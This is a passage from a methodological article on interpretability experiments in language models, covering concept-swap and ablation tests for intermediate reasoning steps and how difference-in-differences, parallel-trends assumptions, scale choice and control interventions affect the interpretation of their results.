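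These rates measure how often the model uses the intermediate step, and they are probably underestimates. A swap may fail because the model answered by a shortcut, or because the intervention missed the place where the model stores the concept. The word directions exist only for words that the model processes as a single unit, and it splits many names into fragments. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, a model answered "Russian". Swapping the directions for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change the answer. The researchers then built a direction for each full name by averaging activations from passages that were about to mention it. Swapping these directions changed the answer to "German".

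The intervention's success also varied with the kind of concept. When the prompt named the concept, as in the France-to-China swap, the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials on facts about countries, but in none of the 48 on facts about number words. The model almost certainly used the number when answering a question about it. It may have handled small numbers outside the word directions, or in a format that these directions don't match.

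A successful swap doesn't by itself show that the model uses the intermediate step. The "spider" direction might contain some of the "8" direction, and the "ant" direction some of the "6" direction. Swapping the animals would then insert the new answer without the model having to look anything up. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the bridge entities with swapping the answers directly, in different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only because it contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has computed the answer.

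Nanda doubts the Frenchness explanation for the same reason. If "France" and "Paris" were both expressions of the same general concept, swapping either should work about equally well in the same layers. Nanda repeated the study's main experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate value were comparably effective on some prompts. So the Frenchness explanation may be right for some prompts in Qwen, even though it fails for Claude on average. An experimenter who finds that a task is step-dependent in one model can't assume the same of another model without repeating the test.

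In other experiments in the study, the intermediate step is less likely to already contain the answer. In one, Claude saw a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its choice or switch, replying with a single letter. The word directions for repeating or switching became active before the answer, and swapping them between the happy and sad versions of the prompt reversed the choice in both. It's hard to see how a direction for "switch" could contain the letter B, since the right letter depends on the previous choice.

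In another experiment, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The researchers replaced one value at a time at different layers, numbered by depth on a scale from 0 to 100. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, and replacing 42 only around layer 79. Replacing the final answer, 49, worked only in the last few layers. The model seems to have used the values in the order that the calculation requires. This is only one calculation, but predicting this order is a stricter test than predicting a drop in accuracy.

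### Which part of the representation matters

The model's representation of a bridge entity may include more than a word direction. To find out how much the rest contributes, the researchers built a probe for each bridge entity without using word directions. For China, for example, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China through various clues and asked various questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the bridge entities. They split each probe into a combination of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. The researchers then swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts.

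| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the predicted answer came top |
|---|---|
| Word directions for the two bridge entities | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder is the larger part of the representation, so size doesn't explain the word directions' greater effect. Holding the word directions fixed reduced the effect of swapping the remainder from 28% to 6%. Most of that effect therefore seems to come from later layers rewriting the concept into the word directions. An experimenter who ablated only the remainder and saw a drop in performance would have found something the model uses, but would have been wrong about its location.

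Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise an objection that applies to this comparison. The researchers found the word directions by looking for directions that influence what the model says, so it's not surprising that these influence it more than other directions do. The remainder is what was left after they removed the word directions. Butlin and his co-authors don't consider the result trivial, since nothing in the method guarantees that the word directions will carry the intermediate steps of reasoning. But selecting directions for their influence gives them an advantage over any control that wasn't selected in the same way.

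### The same swap in different tasks

Two-hop rates measure only what happens in the step-dependent task. The study comes closest to a task-by-intervention design in its Spanish-to-French experiment, which gave the model several tasks with the same passage. The passage never named its language, and the researchers applied the swap only over the words of the question.

| Task with a Spanish passage | Intact | "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
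|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

To test detection of a foreign sentence, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. A model that took the surrounding passage to be French should have overlooked it. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers on nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or answer an inference question, but it hardly affected continuation or detection of the foreign sentence. The language's name was active about equally often in all the tasks. The model therefore represented the language in every task, but swapping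 that representation changed the answer in only some of them.

The second version concerns line length. Claude can continue a passage and break the lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. The researchers gave it 11 passages and three tasks: continue the text, say how many characters the line has, or give the first letter of that number. They then replaced every active number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. In one passage, the reported count changed from 46 to 65 (an exact swap would have given 66), and the first letter changed from F to S. The line breaks stayed where they were. The first-letter question is a particularly good test of whether the model uses the count because the answer isn't a number, so the swap can't have worked just by making the model say one.

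Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, interpret the language result as a difference between routine processing, such as continuing a passage, and flexible processing, such as naming a famous author. Their theory holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its systems at once, and that routine processing does not require this.

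### Are the unaffected tasks a fair comparison?

Using the same passage for every task removes differences in subject matter, vocabulary and length, but other differences remain. The affected tasks in the language experiment require a name or a single word, whereas the unaffected ones require several words of running text or a yes-or-no answer. The tasks may also differ in how easy they are to disturb. A Spanish passage contains evidence of its language in almost every word, and each new Spanish word that the model writes adds more, so the swap might shift the model slightly towards French without making it write a French word. A yes-or-no answer can hide a similar shift, because it changes only when the model's preference crosses the midpoint. The parallel-trends assumption covers whether two tasks are equally easy to disturb.

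These differences weaken the conclusion that the model didn't use the language in the other tasks. The conclusion that it did use the language in the report and inference tasks still holds, because its answers there changed to fit the new language. The test also used only eight passages. Even if the model's answers in some task had followed the swap on all eight, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 63% to 100%.

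The intervention may not have been the same in every task. In the language experiment, the researchers made the swap over the question but not the passage, so a model continuing the text could still draw on an unaltered representation of Spanish at earlier positions. In the character-count experiment, they made the swap at every position, so the model could not do this. But when the model was only continuing the text, the numbers were almost completely absent from the word directions, and swapping two amounts close to zero changes very little. The unchanged line breaks therefore show that the model doesn't store the count as a number word in that task. The researchers don't claim more than that, and they point out that the model must be using the count in some form.

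A task that is unaffected by ablating the word directions may still need the intermediate step, because the model may still have access to the step in another form. Nanda expects such an ablation to remove only a fraction of a concept. Butlin and co-authors suggest that if the model has a shared store of intermediate results, the word directions only approximate it, since many useful concepts have no single word. A changed answer is therefore much stronger evidence that a task needs the step than an unchanged answer is that it doesn't.

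The task labels can also be circular. The researchers chose these tasks because the distinction between flexible and automatic processing seemed clear in them, and they say they can't predict which side an arbitrary task will fall on. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the word directions. Automatic tasks would then survive the intervention by definition, whatever the data showed. The labels are useful in a difference-in-differences only if someone assigns them on other grounds before running the swap.

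### Removing all the active words at once

A broader experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* set the activations along the ten most active word directions at each position in the text to zero, whatever concepts they represented. The researchers spared any word that was a candidate for the intact model's next output, because removing those would simply have stopped it from saying the answer. They did this over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers, which they call light, medium and heavy ablation.

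Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly when intact and almost none under heavy ablation. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed its next-word prediction much less. The researchers then measured the effect on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
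| Falls well below the intact score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
| Larger when the model can't write out its working | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) |

The researchers conclude that the model can still classify and extract information without its active word directions, but can't make inferences about the context and build on them. The table fits a difference in output format almost as well. In the first row's tasks, the model mostly chooses from a few options or finds an answer already in the text, while in the second row's tasks it mostly has to produce its own answer. Output format and dependence on the word directions vary together, so the experiment can't separate them.

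MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but after the ablation MMLU scores stayed close to the intact level while TriviaQA scores collapsed, even though many trivia questions take only one step of recall. If the need for an intermediate step explained the difference, one-step trivia should have behaved more like MMLU. Perhaps the listed options make MMLU easier to answer when recall is impaired. Guessing also keeps multiple-choice scores from falling much below chance, but that alone can't explain why they barely fell. An experimenter could investigate by asking the same questions with and without options and applying the same ablation in both formats. Each two-hop question should also be paired with a one-hop question in the same format.

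The broader experiment included a control that ablated random directions over the medium band of layers. The researchers used this control with the two-hop questions and ordinary text, but their chart of the fourteen tasks compares the ablated model only with the intact model and with Haiku. Haiku is useful for judging the size of a drop, but it had no intervention applied to it, so it can't show how much general damage would lower performance on each task. The chart therefore supports a difference-in-differences for any pair of tasks but not a triple difference.

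A separate experiment did include control disturbances of the same size as the ablation. The researchers asked three Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and rated how often the answers used the language of experience. Ablating the word directions sharply reduced this language, while the controls left it close to its usual level. Stories written under the ablation were almost as good as before, though they also contained less of this language. The experiment measured a style of writing, not whether a right answer depends on a particular step, but the same controls would have strengthened the comparison of fourteen tasks.

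### Closer matches

The study's best-matched pair of tasks comes from an experiment on naming and avoiding a concept. The model reads a sentence that implies a country without naming it, such as one about a holiday with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and a well-known iron tower. It must then name either the country described or a different one. Both tasks use the same sentence and require a country's name as the answer, so neither subject matter nor output format can explain a difference between them. The researchers kept 63 items on which the intact model did well at both tasks, giving the implied country a probability of at least 0.85 when naming it and at most 0.15 when avoiding it.

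The researchers then ablated the direction for the implied concept, "France". In the later layers, this made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question. In the earlier layers (38 to 54 on the scale from 0 to 100), it had almost no effect on naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Merely making the word harder to say should have had the opposite effect. As a control, the researchers disturbed another concept of the same type, such as a different country, by the same amount, and this affected avoidance significantly less. If the avoidance task were just more fragile, the control should have disrupted it about as much.

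Both questions seem logically to require the model to work out that the sentence is about France, but the early representation of France was important only for avoiding France in the answer. The model could still name France with that direction removed, perhaps because it identified the country again in later layers or had a representation of it outside the word directions. A task can therefore require a step without depending on a particular representation of that step. An experimenter could reasonably have labelled naming as the step-dependent task. If they had then ablated only the early layers, they would have found almost no loss and might have concluded that the model never infers the country.

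Dehaene and Naccache proposed another close match, based on experiments in which animals learn to connect two events separated by a pause. In the version for language models, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". The experimenter varies the number of irrelevant words between them. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results in which ablating the word directions impairs the model's prediction of the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent. The rule and the correct answer are the same in both conditions, but the distance differs, and a longer distance may make the task harder for reasons unrelated to holding "violin" in mind.

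## The parallel-trends assumption and the choice of scale

A longer gap between two paired words may make a prediction harder as well as making it depend on a remembered value. The same concern applies to most step-dependent tasks, because needing an extra step usually makes a task harder. Difference-in-differences handles this only by assuming that general damage would reduce performance on both tasks by the same amount.

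### What the assumption states

Keep S and M for accuracy on the step-dependent and matched tasks, with 0 for the intact network and 1 for the intervention. Let S* be the accuracy that the step-dependent task would have under the intervention if it did not need the step. The parallel-trends assumption is

S0 − S* = M0 − M1.

In the earlier example, S* is 80 − 8 = 72%, and the estimate of 32 points is the gap between S* and S1.

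No run of the network can measure S*, because the intervention disturbs the step and does its general damage at the same time. Economists can't observe their counterfactual either, so they often check whether the two groups moved in parallel before either was treated. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, repeat a warning that parallel movement before a treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel movement after it. In a network experiment, control interventions are the closest equivalent to earlier periods. If ten random ablations each lower performance on the two tasks by about the same amount, the assumption becomes more believable, but the target ablation may still do general damage of a different kind.

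### Two recalls break more easily than one

Suppose a model recalls any single fact correctly 95% of the time and an intervention lowers this to 85%. Suppose also that the two recalls in a two-hop question succeed or fail independently, as in the first section's fragile task.

| | Intact | Damaged | Loss in points | Loss in log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recall | 95% | 85% | 10 | 0.111 |
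| Two recalls | 90.25% | 72.25% | 18 | 0.222 |

The difference-in-differences is 8 points, even though the intervention did not affect the link that carries "spider" from one recall to the other.

The last column suggests a better null hypothesis than a difference of zero. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so if two-recall accuracy is the square of one-recall accuracy, its logarithm falls exactly twice as far. An experimenter can therefore compute

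excess = ln(S0/S1) − 2 ln(M0/M1),

which is zero if general damage to independent recalls explains everything. (For a chain of three recalls, the 2 becomes a 3.)

In the running example, ln(80/40) is 0.693 and twice ln(82/74) is 0.205, which leaves an excess of 0.488. In terms of accuracy, the matched task kept 74/82, or 90.2%, of its original score, so two recalls should keep 81.4%. That would put the step-dependent task at 65%, but it scored 40%, so about 25 of the original 32 points remain under the stricter comparison. The excess almost disappears for the first section's fragile task, where falls from 80% to 40% and from 89% to 63% leave only 0.002.

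To test whether the excess differs from zero, the experimenter can resample the prompts many times and recompute the excess each time. The uncertainty is larger than for a plain difference of log accuracies because the formula doubles the matched task's loss, which also doubles its sampling error. With 200 prompts per task, and treating the two runs of each prompt as independent, the standard error in the example is about 0.14, so the excess is more than three standard errors above zero.

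One matched task may not represent both recalls well, because identifying an animal from its webs could be much easier to damage than remembering how many legs a spider has. Asking the two halves as separate questions is safer. The share of its accuracy that the two-hop task should keep is then the product of the shares that the halves keep. If identifying the animal keeps 80% of its accuracy and recalling its number of legs keeps 95%, the two-hop task should keep 76%. This prediction assumes that the damage reduces each recall by the same proportion inside the two-hop question as outside it, but it doesn't require the intact accuracies to multiply correctly.

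Recalls are seldom independent, since a model that recalls one fact about an animal is probably more likely to recall others. For example, half the prompts might concern famous animals, on which recall stays at 100%, while recall on the rest falls from 90% to 70%. Average recall still falls from 95% to 85%, but two-recall accuracy now falls from 90.5% to 74.5%, and the excess is −0.03. Here the null hypothesis predicts slightly too much damage, so a positive excess is a little stronger evidence than it looks.

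Even a large excess could arise without the bridge entity being lost. The second recall in a two-hop question happens in later layers because it depends on the result of the first. An ablation in those layers could damage that recall while barely affecting the stand-alone question about spiders, which the model answers in earlier layers.

### The sign can depend on the scale

Log accuracy and percentage points gave different results for the same damage. Both can also differ from log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for accuracy p, in which task they show losing more. An intervention might, for example, lower accuracy from 70% to 45% on the step-dependent task and from 95% to 85% on the matched task.

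| Scale | Loss, step-dependent task | Loss, matched task | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Log accuracy | 0.44 | 0.11 | +0.33 |
| Log-odds | 1.05 | 1.21 | −0.16 |

The negative sign reflects a real pattern in the errors, which tripled on the matched task, from 5% to 15%, but less than doubled on the step-dependent task. The step-dependent task suffered more if we count lost correct answers, but slightly less if we compare odds.

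Every row uses the same four accuracies, so more data can't settle which row to believe. The choice depends on how general damage works. If it makes each recall fail a fixed proportion of the time, log accuracy is the natural scale. If it weakens the evidence for the right answer by a fixed amount on every prompt, log-odds is. Percentage points would be natural if damage caused errors on the same share of all prompts, however difficult they were, but it's hard to think of a mechanism that would do this. Percentage points are still worth reporting because readers understand them, but they are a weak basis for assuming parallel trends.

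*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether longer written reasoning harms language models' answers to questions where they can't judge the reliability of their own evidence. The decision rule required both a negative interaction between reasoning length and question type in a statistical model and a fall of more than 6 percentage points on the uncertain questions. The fall was 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5, and control questions with definite answers showed no such fall. The threshold in points guards against an interaction too small to matter, but not against one that depends on the choice of scale, because it applies to the fall on one type of question rather than to the difference between the falls on the two types.

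### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined people recalling items after 5 or 20 seconds in two conditions, with the share recalled falling further in one condition than in the other. This does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because the share recalled is only an indirect measure of the quality of the information still in memory, which is what interests the psychologist. Loftus drew four curves that could link the two, all of them rising throughout. With two of the curves, the condition with the larger drop in recall also lost more information. With another the losses were equal, and with the last the other condition lost more. Under all four curves, one condition gave better memory and memory declined over time, so only the interaction depended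 on the choice of curve.

An interaction is removable if some increasing rescaling of the outcome makes it vanish. Here is the difference-in-differences on an arbitrary increasing scale g, with its terms rearranged:

[g(S0) − g(M0)] + [g(M1) − g(S1)].

If the intact network does at least as well on the step-dependent task as on the matched task, and the damaged network does worse on the step-dependent task, the first bracket is zero or positive and the second is positive. The estimate is then positive on every increasing scale. Loftus calls this pattern a crossover, because the lines for the two tasks meet or cross on a graph. The only other crossover with a positive estimate occurs when the intervention lowers accuracy on the step-dependent task and raises it, or leaves it unchanged, on the matched task.

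The interaction in the last table is removable, and switching to log-odds nearly removes it. The interaction in the running example is also strictly removable, because the intact network was 2 points better on the matched task. But the scale that removed it would have to treat the step from 80% to 82% as equal to the step from 40% to 74%, which few people would defend. In log-odds the estimate is still +1.32. Whether a removable interaction deserves suspicion depends on how strange the scale would have to be, and the experimenter can work that out from the four accuracies.

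Knowing the general shape of the curve is of limited help. Loftus shows that if the curve flattens towards the top, as accuracy does near 100%, an interaction is safe to interpret when the two lines spread apart at high accuracy and unsafe when they come together there. An experimenter looking for an intermediate step wants two tasks with similar accuracy in the intact network and very different accuracy in the damaged one, which is the unsafe pattern unless the lines actually meet.

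Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, looked at how psychologists had treated the problem in the 33 years after Loftus. Among 66 significant 2-by-2 interactions published in one journal in 2008, they classed 4 as nonremovable. When they showed 100 students and academics a removable interaction, only 4 recognised it as one. The paper also adds a borderline class for lines that touch without crossing. Such an interaction survives rescaling only if the two conditions where the lines touch are truly equal. A non-significant difference between them doesn't establish that, especially when one condition is so easy or so hard that no difference could have shown.

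Finding no interaction can be just as misleading. Wagenmakers and colleagues use a standard model of how people make quick decisions to show that slowing someone from 300 to 350 milliseconds requires a much larger loss of evidence quality than slowing them from 600 to 650. Equal losses of accuracy in a network could likewise result from unequal damage, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that a task can be done without the step.

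### Scores for individual prompts

Trends in pay that are parallel in dollars may not be parallel in logarithms. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that parallel trends hold under every increasing transformation of the outcome only if they hold for the whole distribution, meaning that the share of people below every level changes by the same amount in both groups.

This can happen in three ways. The two groups may have identical distributions in each period, as they would if researchers had assigned people to them at random. Or neither group's distribution would have changed without the treatment. Or the population may be a mixture of these two cases. In Roth and Sant'Anna's example, half the workers are young, and their pay changes over time but is the same in both groups. The rest are older, and their pay differs between the groups but never changes.

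In a network experiment, the groups are the tasks, and the change over time becomes the change from the intact network to a generally damaged one. General damage does occur, which rules out the case where nothing changes. An estimate that is robust to the choice of scale therefore requires the scores of step-dependent and matched prompts to have the same distribution, not just the same average, at least among the prompts that general damage affects.

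The theorem transforms each unit's outcome before averaging. If every prompt scores 1 or 0, a transformation only changes the two values that stand for right and wrong, so trends in accuracy that were parallel stay parallel. Taking the log-odds of a task's accuracy transforms the average instead, so the theorem does not rule out the reversal in the earlier table. The theorem matters when each prompt has a graded score, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

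With graded scores, the condition is partly testable. Suppose 60% of matched prompts score above 0.9 in the intact network and 20% do so under the intervention, a fall of 40 points. If only 30% of step-dependent prompts score above 0.9 in the intact network, the same fall would leave an impossible −10% above 0.9, so the assumption can't hold on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna found a similar violation in data on minimum wages in American states between 2007 and 2015, where the condition implied a negative number of workers earning roughly 5 to 7 dollars an hour. With 2010 as the starting year, the data didn't contradict the condition, though passing the test doesn't prove it.

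### Floors and ceilings

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rarely falls much below the guessing rate. If a matched task has four options and the intact model scores 30% on it, accuracy can fall only about 5 points. Almost any damage to a step-dependent task on which the model scores higher will then produce a positive estimate. A floor can also hide damage to the step-dependent task. Once an intervention has reduced accuracy on that task to the guessing rate, a stronger intervention can barely reduce it further but can still reduce accuracy on the matched task, which shrinks the estimate.

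A correction for guessing turns accuracy p into (p − c)/(1 − c), where c is the guessing rate. With four options, 80% becomes 73% and 40% becomes 20%. The correction assumes that, on each question, a model either reliably gives the right answer or guesses uniformly at random among the options. Damaged networks often don't guess uniformly; an ablation might leave one answering "A" every time.

Ceilings are harder to notice because a high score looks like a good result. Suppose the model chooses the answer with the highest internal score, and the margin is that answer's lead over the next highest. Margins are spread evenly between 3 and 6 units on the matched task and between 1 and 4 on the step-dependent task, and the model answers everything correctly. An intervention then reduces every margin by 2 units. No matched answers change, but a third of the step-dependent answers do, so the difference-in-differences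 is 33 points even though the margins fell by the same amount on both tasks. Because the intact model is equally accurate on both tasks, the lines touch, and the interaction looks like one that no rescaling could remove. Wagenmakers and colleagues introduced their borderline class partly to stop researchers from claiming a nonremovable interaction on this basis.

Converting accuracy to log-odds removes the floor and ceiling but adds no information. The log-odds is infinite for a task with no errors, and it is very unstable when accuracy is near 100%. With 200 prompts, going from one error to two lowers the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 100 errors to 101 lowers it by 0.02. If an experimenter switches to log-odds because a matched task scores 99%, the estimate may depend on one prompt.

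### What log-probability does and doesn't solve

The obvious remedy for hidden margins is to record the probability the model gives the right answer, usually as a logarithm. Log-probability shows damage before the answer changes. In the example with margins, it would have shown a loss on the matched task that accuracy missed.

Log-probability still compresses differences near the top of its range, since no probability exceeds 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers log-probability by about 0.1 but log-odds by 2.4. Log-probability also has no lower bound, so a few prompts with very large drops can dominate the average. If the probability of a single answer drops from near 1 to one in a billion, its log-probability falls by about 21, about as much as 200 prompts falling by 0.1 each.

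Differences in answer length can also create a spurious effect. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If damage lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.5, a three-token city name loses 1.5 and a one-token name loses 0.5, a difference of 1 that comes only from length. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this case but distorts others. Once a model has written "Buenos", the word "Aires" is almost certain, so most of the damage falls on the first token, and dividing the total by two makes the damage look half as large. It's better to use answers of the same length, or the same set of answers, in both tasks.

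A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, which isn't guaranteed. An intervention can change calibration without changing any answer. For example, if every question has two possible answers, an intervention that halves every margin, measured in log-odds, makes the model less confident but leaves its answers the same.

| Task | Margin | Loss in accuracy | Loss in log-probability | Loss in log-odds |
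|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-dependent | 1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Matched | 4 to 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 2 |

The difference-in-differences is zero in accuracy, slightly positive in log-probability and −1.5 in log-odds. None of the three is evidence of damage to an intermediate step, because the model has only come to assign lower probability to answers it still gets right. Comparing the right answer with a particular wrong answer, such as eight legs with six, cancels any change that affects both equally, but a general loss of confidence still shrinks the gap between them. Reporting accuracy next to a probability measure at least makes such a loss visible.

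### Choosing tasks that make the assumption easier to believe

Matching the tasks on intact performance removes most of the dependence on scale. If both start at 80%, the first bracket in the rearranged formula is zero, and the sign of the estimate is simply the sign of M1 − S1. Making the step-dependent task the easier one is better still. If it falls from 85% to 45% while its match falls from 80% to 72%, the lines cross, and no increasing scale can reverse the result. An experimenter could arrange this by pairing two-hop questions about famous things with single recalls about obscure ones. (Picking individual prompts by how well the model happened to do on them brings a bias of its own, which the section on item selection takes up.)

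A crossover still does not prove that the task needs the step. In the earlier example, each recall falls from 95% to 85%, keeping about 89.5% of its accuracy, and the two-recall task falls from 90.25% to 72.25%. Suppose the matched task is a harder single recall that starts at 85% and keeps the same proportion, ending at 76%. The two-recall task was ahead by 5 points and is now behind by almost 4. The interaction is nonremovable, yet general damage produced all of it. A crossover rules out the choice of scale as the source of the interaction, but one task can still be more fragile because it requires more recalls.

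A matched task with the same number of recalls deals with that directly. For example, the model could be asked for both the number of legs on a spider and the number of wheels on a tricycle, scoring a point only if both are right. This takes two recalls, but neither depends on the result of the other. General damage to independent recalls should then lower the scores on the two tasks by about the same amount.

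Several matched tasks are better than one because each has its own peculiarities. Suppose three of them score 70%, 80% and 90% intact and lose 12, 9 and 6 points. Loss then seems to depend smoothly on difficulty, and a step-dependent task that starts at 80% and loses 40 points is far outside the pattern. If the three had instead lost 5, 30 and 12 points, unrelated features of a task could change its loss by 25 points, so a loss 10 points larger than that of any single matched task would be weak evidence.

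Splitting the prompts by difficulty helps when the tasks contain different mixtures of easy and hard ones. Sawarni and colleagues formalise this by requiring parallel trends only within groups that share the same background characteristics. Suppose general damage lowers scores by 5 points on easy prompts and 25 on hard ones, whatever the task. If 80% of the step-dependent prompts are hard and only 20% of the matched ones are, the losses are 21 and 9 points, and the estimate of 12 points comes entirely from the difference in mixture. Within each level of difficulty, the estimate is zero. Difficulty has to be defined by something the intervention can't affect, such as how often the entity appears in a large body of text. Grouping prompts by how the damaged network did on them would make the groups depend on the outcome being measured.

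### Varying the strength of the intervention

An experimenter can apply an ablation at 25%, 50% or 75% strength by moving activations only that fraction of the way towards their replacement values. The experimenter can then choose a strength at which performance on neither task has reached its floor.

It also allows a comparison that hardly depends on scale. The experimenter strengthens the control intervention until it lowers the score on the matched task as much as the target intervention does, for example to 74%. If the step-dependent task then scores 66% under the control and 40% under the target, the target did more damage on any increasing scale, because both scores come from the same task. This also addresses the objection that the control in the earlier example was too weak.

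With three tasks and three strengths, an interaction can be nonremovable even if no lines cross. Loftus takes the test for this from measurement theory, where it is called double cancellation. The accuracies below are Loftus's, with new labels.

| | Intact | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy matched task | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Hard matched task | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Step-dependent task | 55% | 35% | 10% |

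No scale makes the effects of task and intervention strength additive in this table. On such a scale, the gap between the easy and hard tasks would have to be larger than the harm from a half-strength intervention, because the easy task at half strength (70%) scores higher than the hard task intact (65%). The gap between the hard and step-dependent tasks would have to be larger than the further harm from half to full strength, because the hard task at full strength (45%) scores higher than the step-dependent task at half strength (35%). The two gaps together would then be larger than the harm from a full-strength intervention, so the easy task at full strength would score higher than the step-dependent task intact, but it scores lower (50% against 55%). The test doesn't show which task departs from the additive pattern, though, and the easy task's score also fell a long way in this table.

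### Putting bounds on the violation

Some doubt will remain, so the experimenter can ask how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the result. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) lists such sensitivity analyses among the main ways of dealing with doubtful trends. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes a widely used version by Rambachan and Roth, who assume that the violation after treatment is no larger than some multiple of the largest violation before it. The researcher chooses the multiple and can base the bound on the average earlier violation instead of the largest.

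Control interventions can take the place of the earlier periods. Suppose three interventions that are not aimed at the step give differences-in-differences of 3, −2 and 5 points. If the parallel-trends violation under the target intervention is no larger than the largest of these, 5 points in either direction, the estimate of 32 points becomes a range from 27 to 37. If the violation can be twice as large, the range is 22 to 42. The range includes zero only if the violation can be at least 6.4 times as large.

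Whether a multiple of 6.4 is reassuring depends on how strong the controls were. If a control lowers each recall from 95% to 94%, accuracy falls by 1 point on a task that needs one recall and by 1.9 points on a task that needs two independent recalls, so the spurious difference-in-differences is 0.9 points. General damage that lowers each recall to 85% produces a spurious difference of 8 points, about nine times as large. A multiple of 6.4 would therefore not be enough with controls that weak. The bounds are most informative when the controls lower accuracy on the matched task about as much as the target intervention does.

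### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

Comparing two interventions on a single task avoids many of these problems. Li and Subramani, for example, compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the circuits of five other tasks. They tested five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating expressions of "true" and "false", naming the person who receives something in a sentence, reading an object's colour from a passage, and easy and hard school science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for importance in at least half of 1,000 examples. They measured accuracy on 200 new examples of each task.

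The specificity gap is the difference between the two losses. Both losses start from the same intact accuracy, so if a task's own circuit does more damage than another circuit, it does so on every increasing scale. A circuit could still do more damage to its own task only because it is more harmful to every task. Averaging the gap over all six tasks addresses this, because each circuit then counts equally often as a task's own circuit and as another task's. If the loss were just the task's fragility plus the circuit's harmfulness, in percentage points, the average gap would be exactly zero.

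The table lists the average gaps of 0.7 and 5.4 points given earlier alongside the others. EAP-IG and RelP are methods for estimating the importance of components without ablating each one separately.

| Circuits made of | Method | Gap, activations set to zero | Gap, activations set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
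| Individual neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Individual neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits made of heads and blocks, task fragility and general harm could explain almost all of the effect of ablation, probably because the circuits overlapped. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do work that any task needs. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components exclusive to one circuit in each pair. For most circuits, this harmed the circuit's own task no more than the other tasks. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Circuits made of neurons overlapped very little and showed much larger gaps between their own task and the others, which general fragility explains poorly.

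Floor and ceiling effects limit what two of the six tasks can show. The models always named the recipient correctly, and ablating that task's neuron circuit did not change accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from features, which are learned patterns of activation. Ablating the 256 features shared by the recipient sentences left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features of each individual sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 units. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that those that identify the name vary from sentence to sentence.

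On the true-or-false task, the same model scored 51% before any ablation, where guessing gives 50%. Li and Subramani divided each loss in this analysis by the accuracy before ablation, to compare tasks with different starting points. This helps with tasks that start at 80% and 100%, but on the true-or-false task it treats the whole 51% as accuracy the model could lose, even though guessing would still score 50%.

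## Control interventions that do damage of their own

Li and Subramani compared two interventions on the same task, as many experimenters do with a target and a control. The difference between their results depends on the control as much as on the target, so a harmful control can make a useless target intervention look beneficial.

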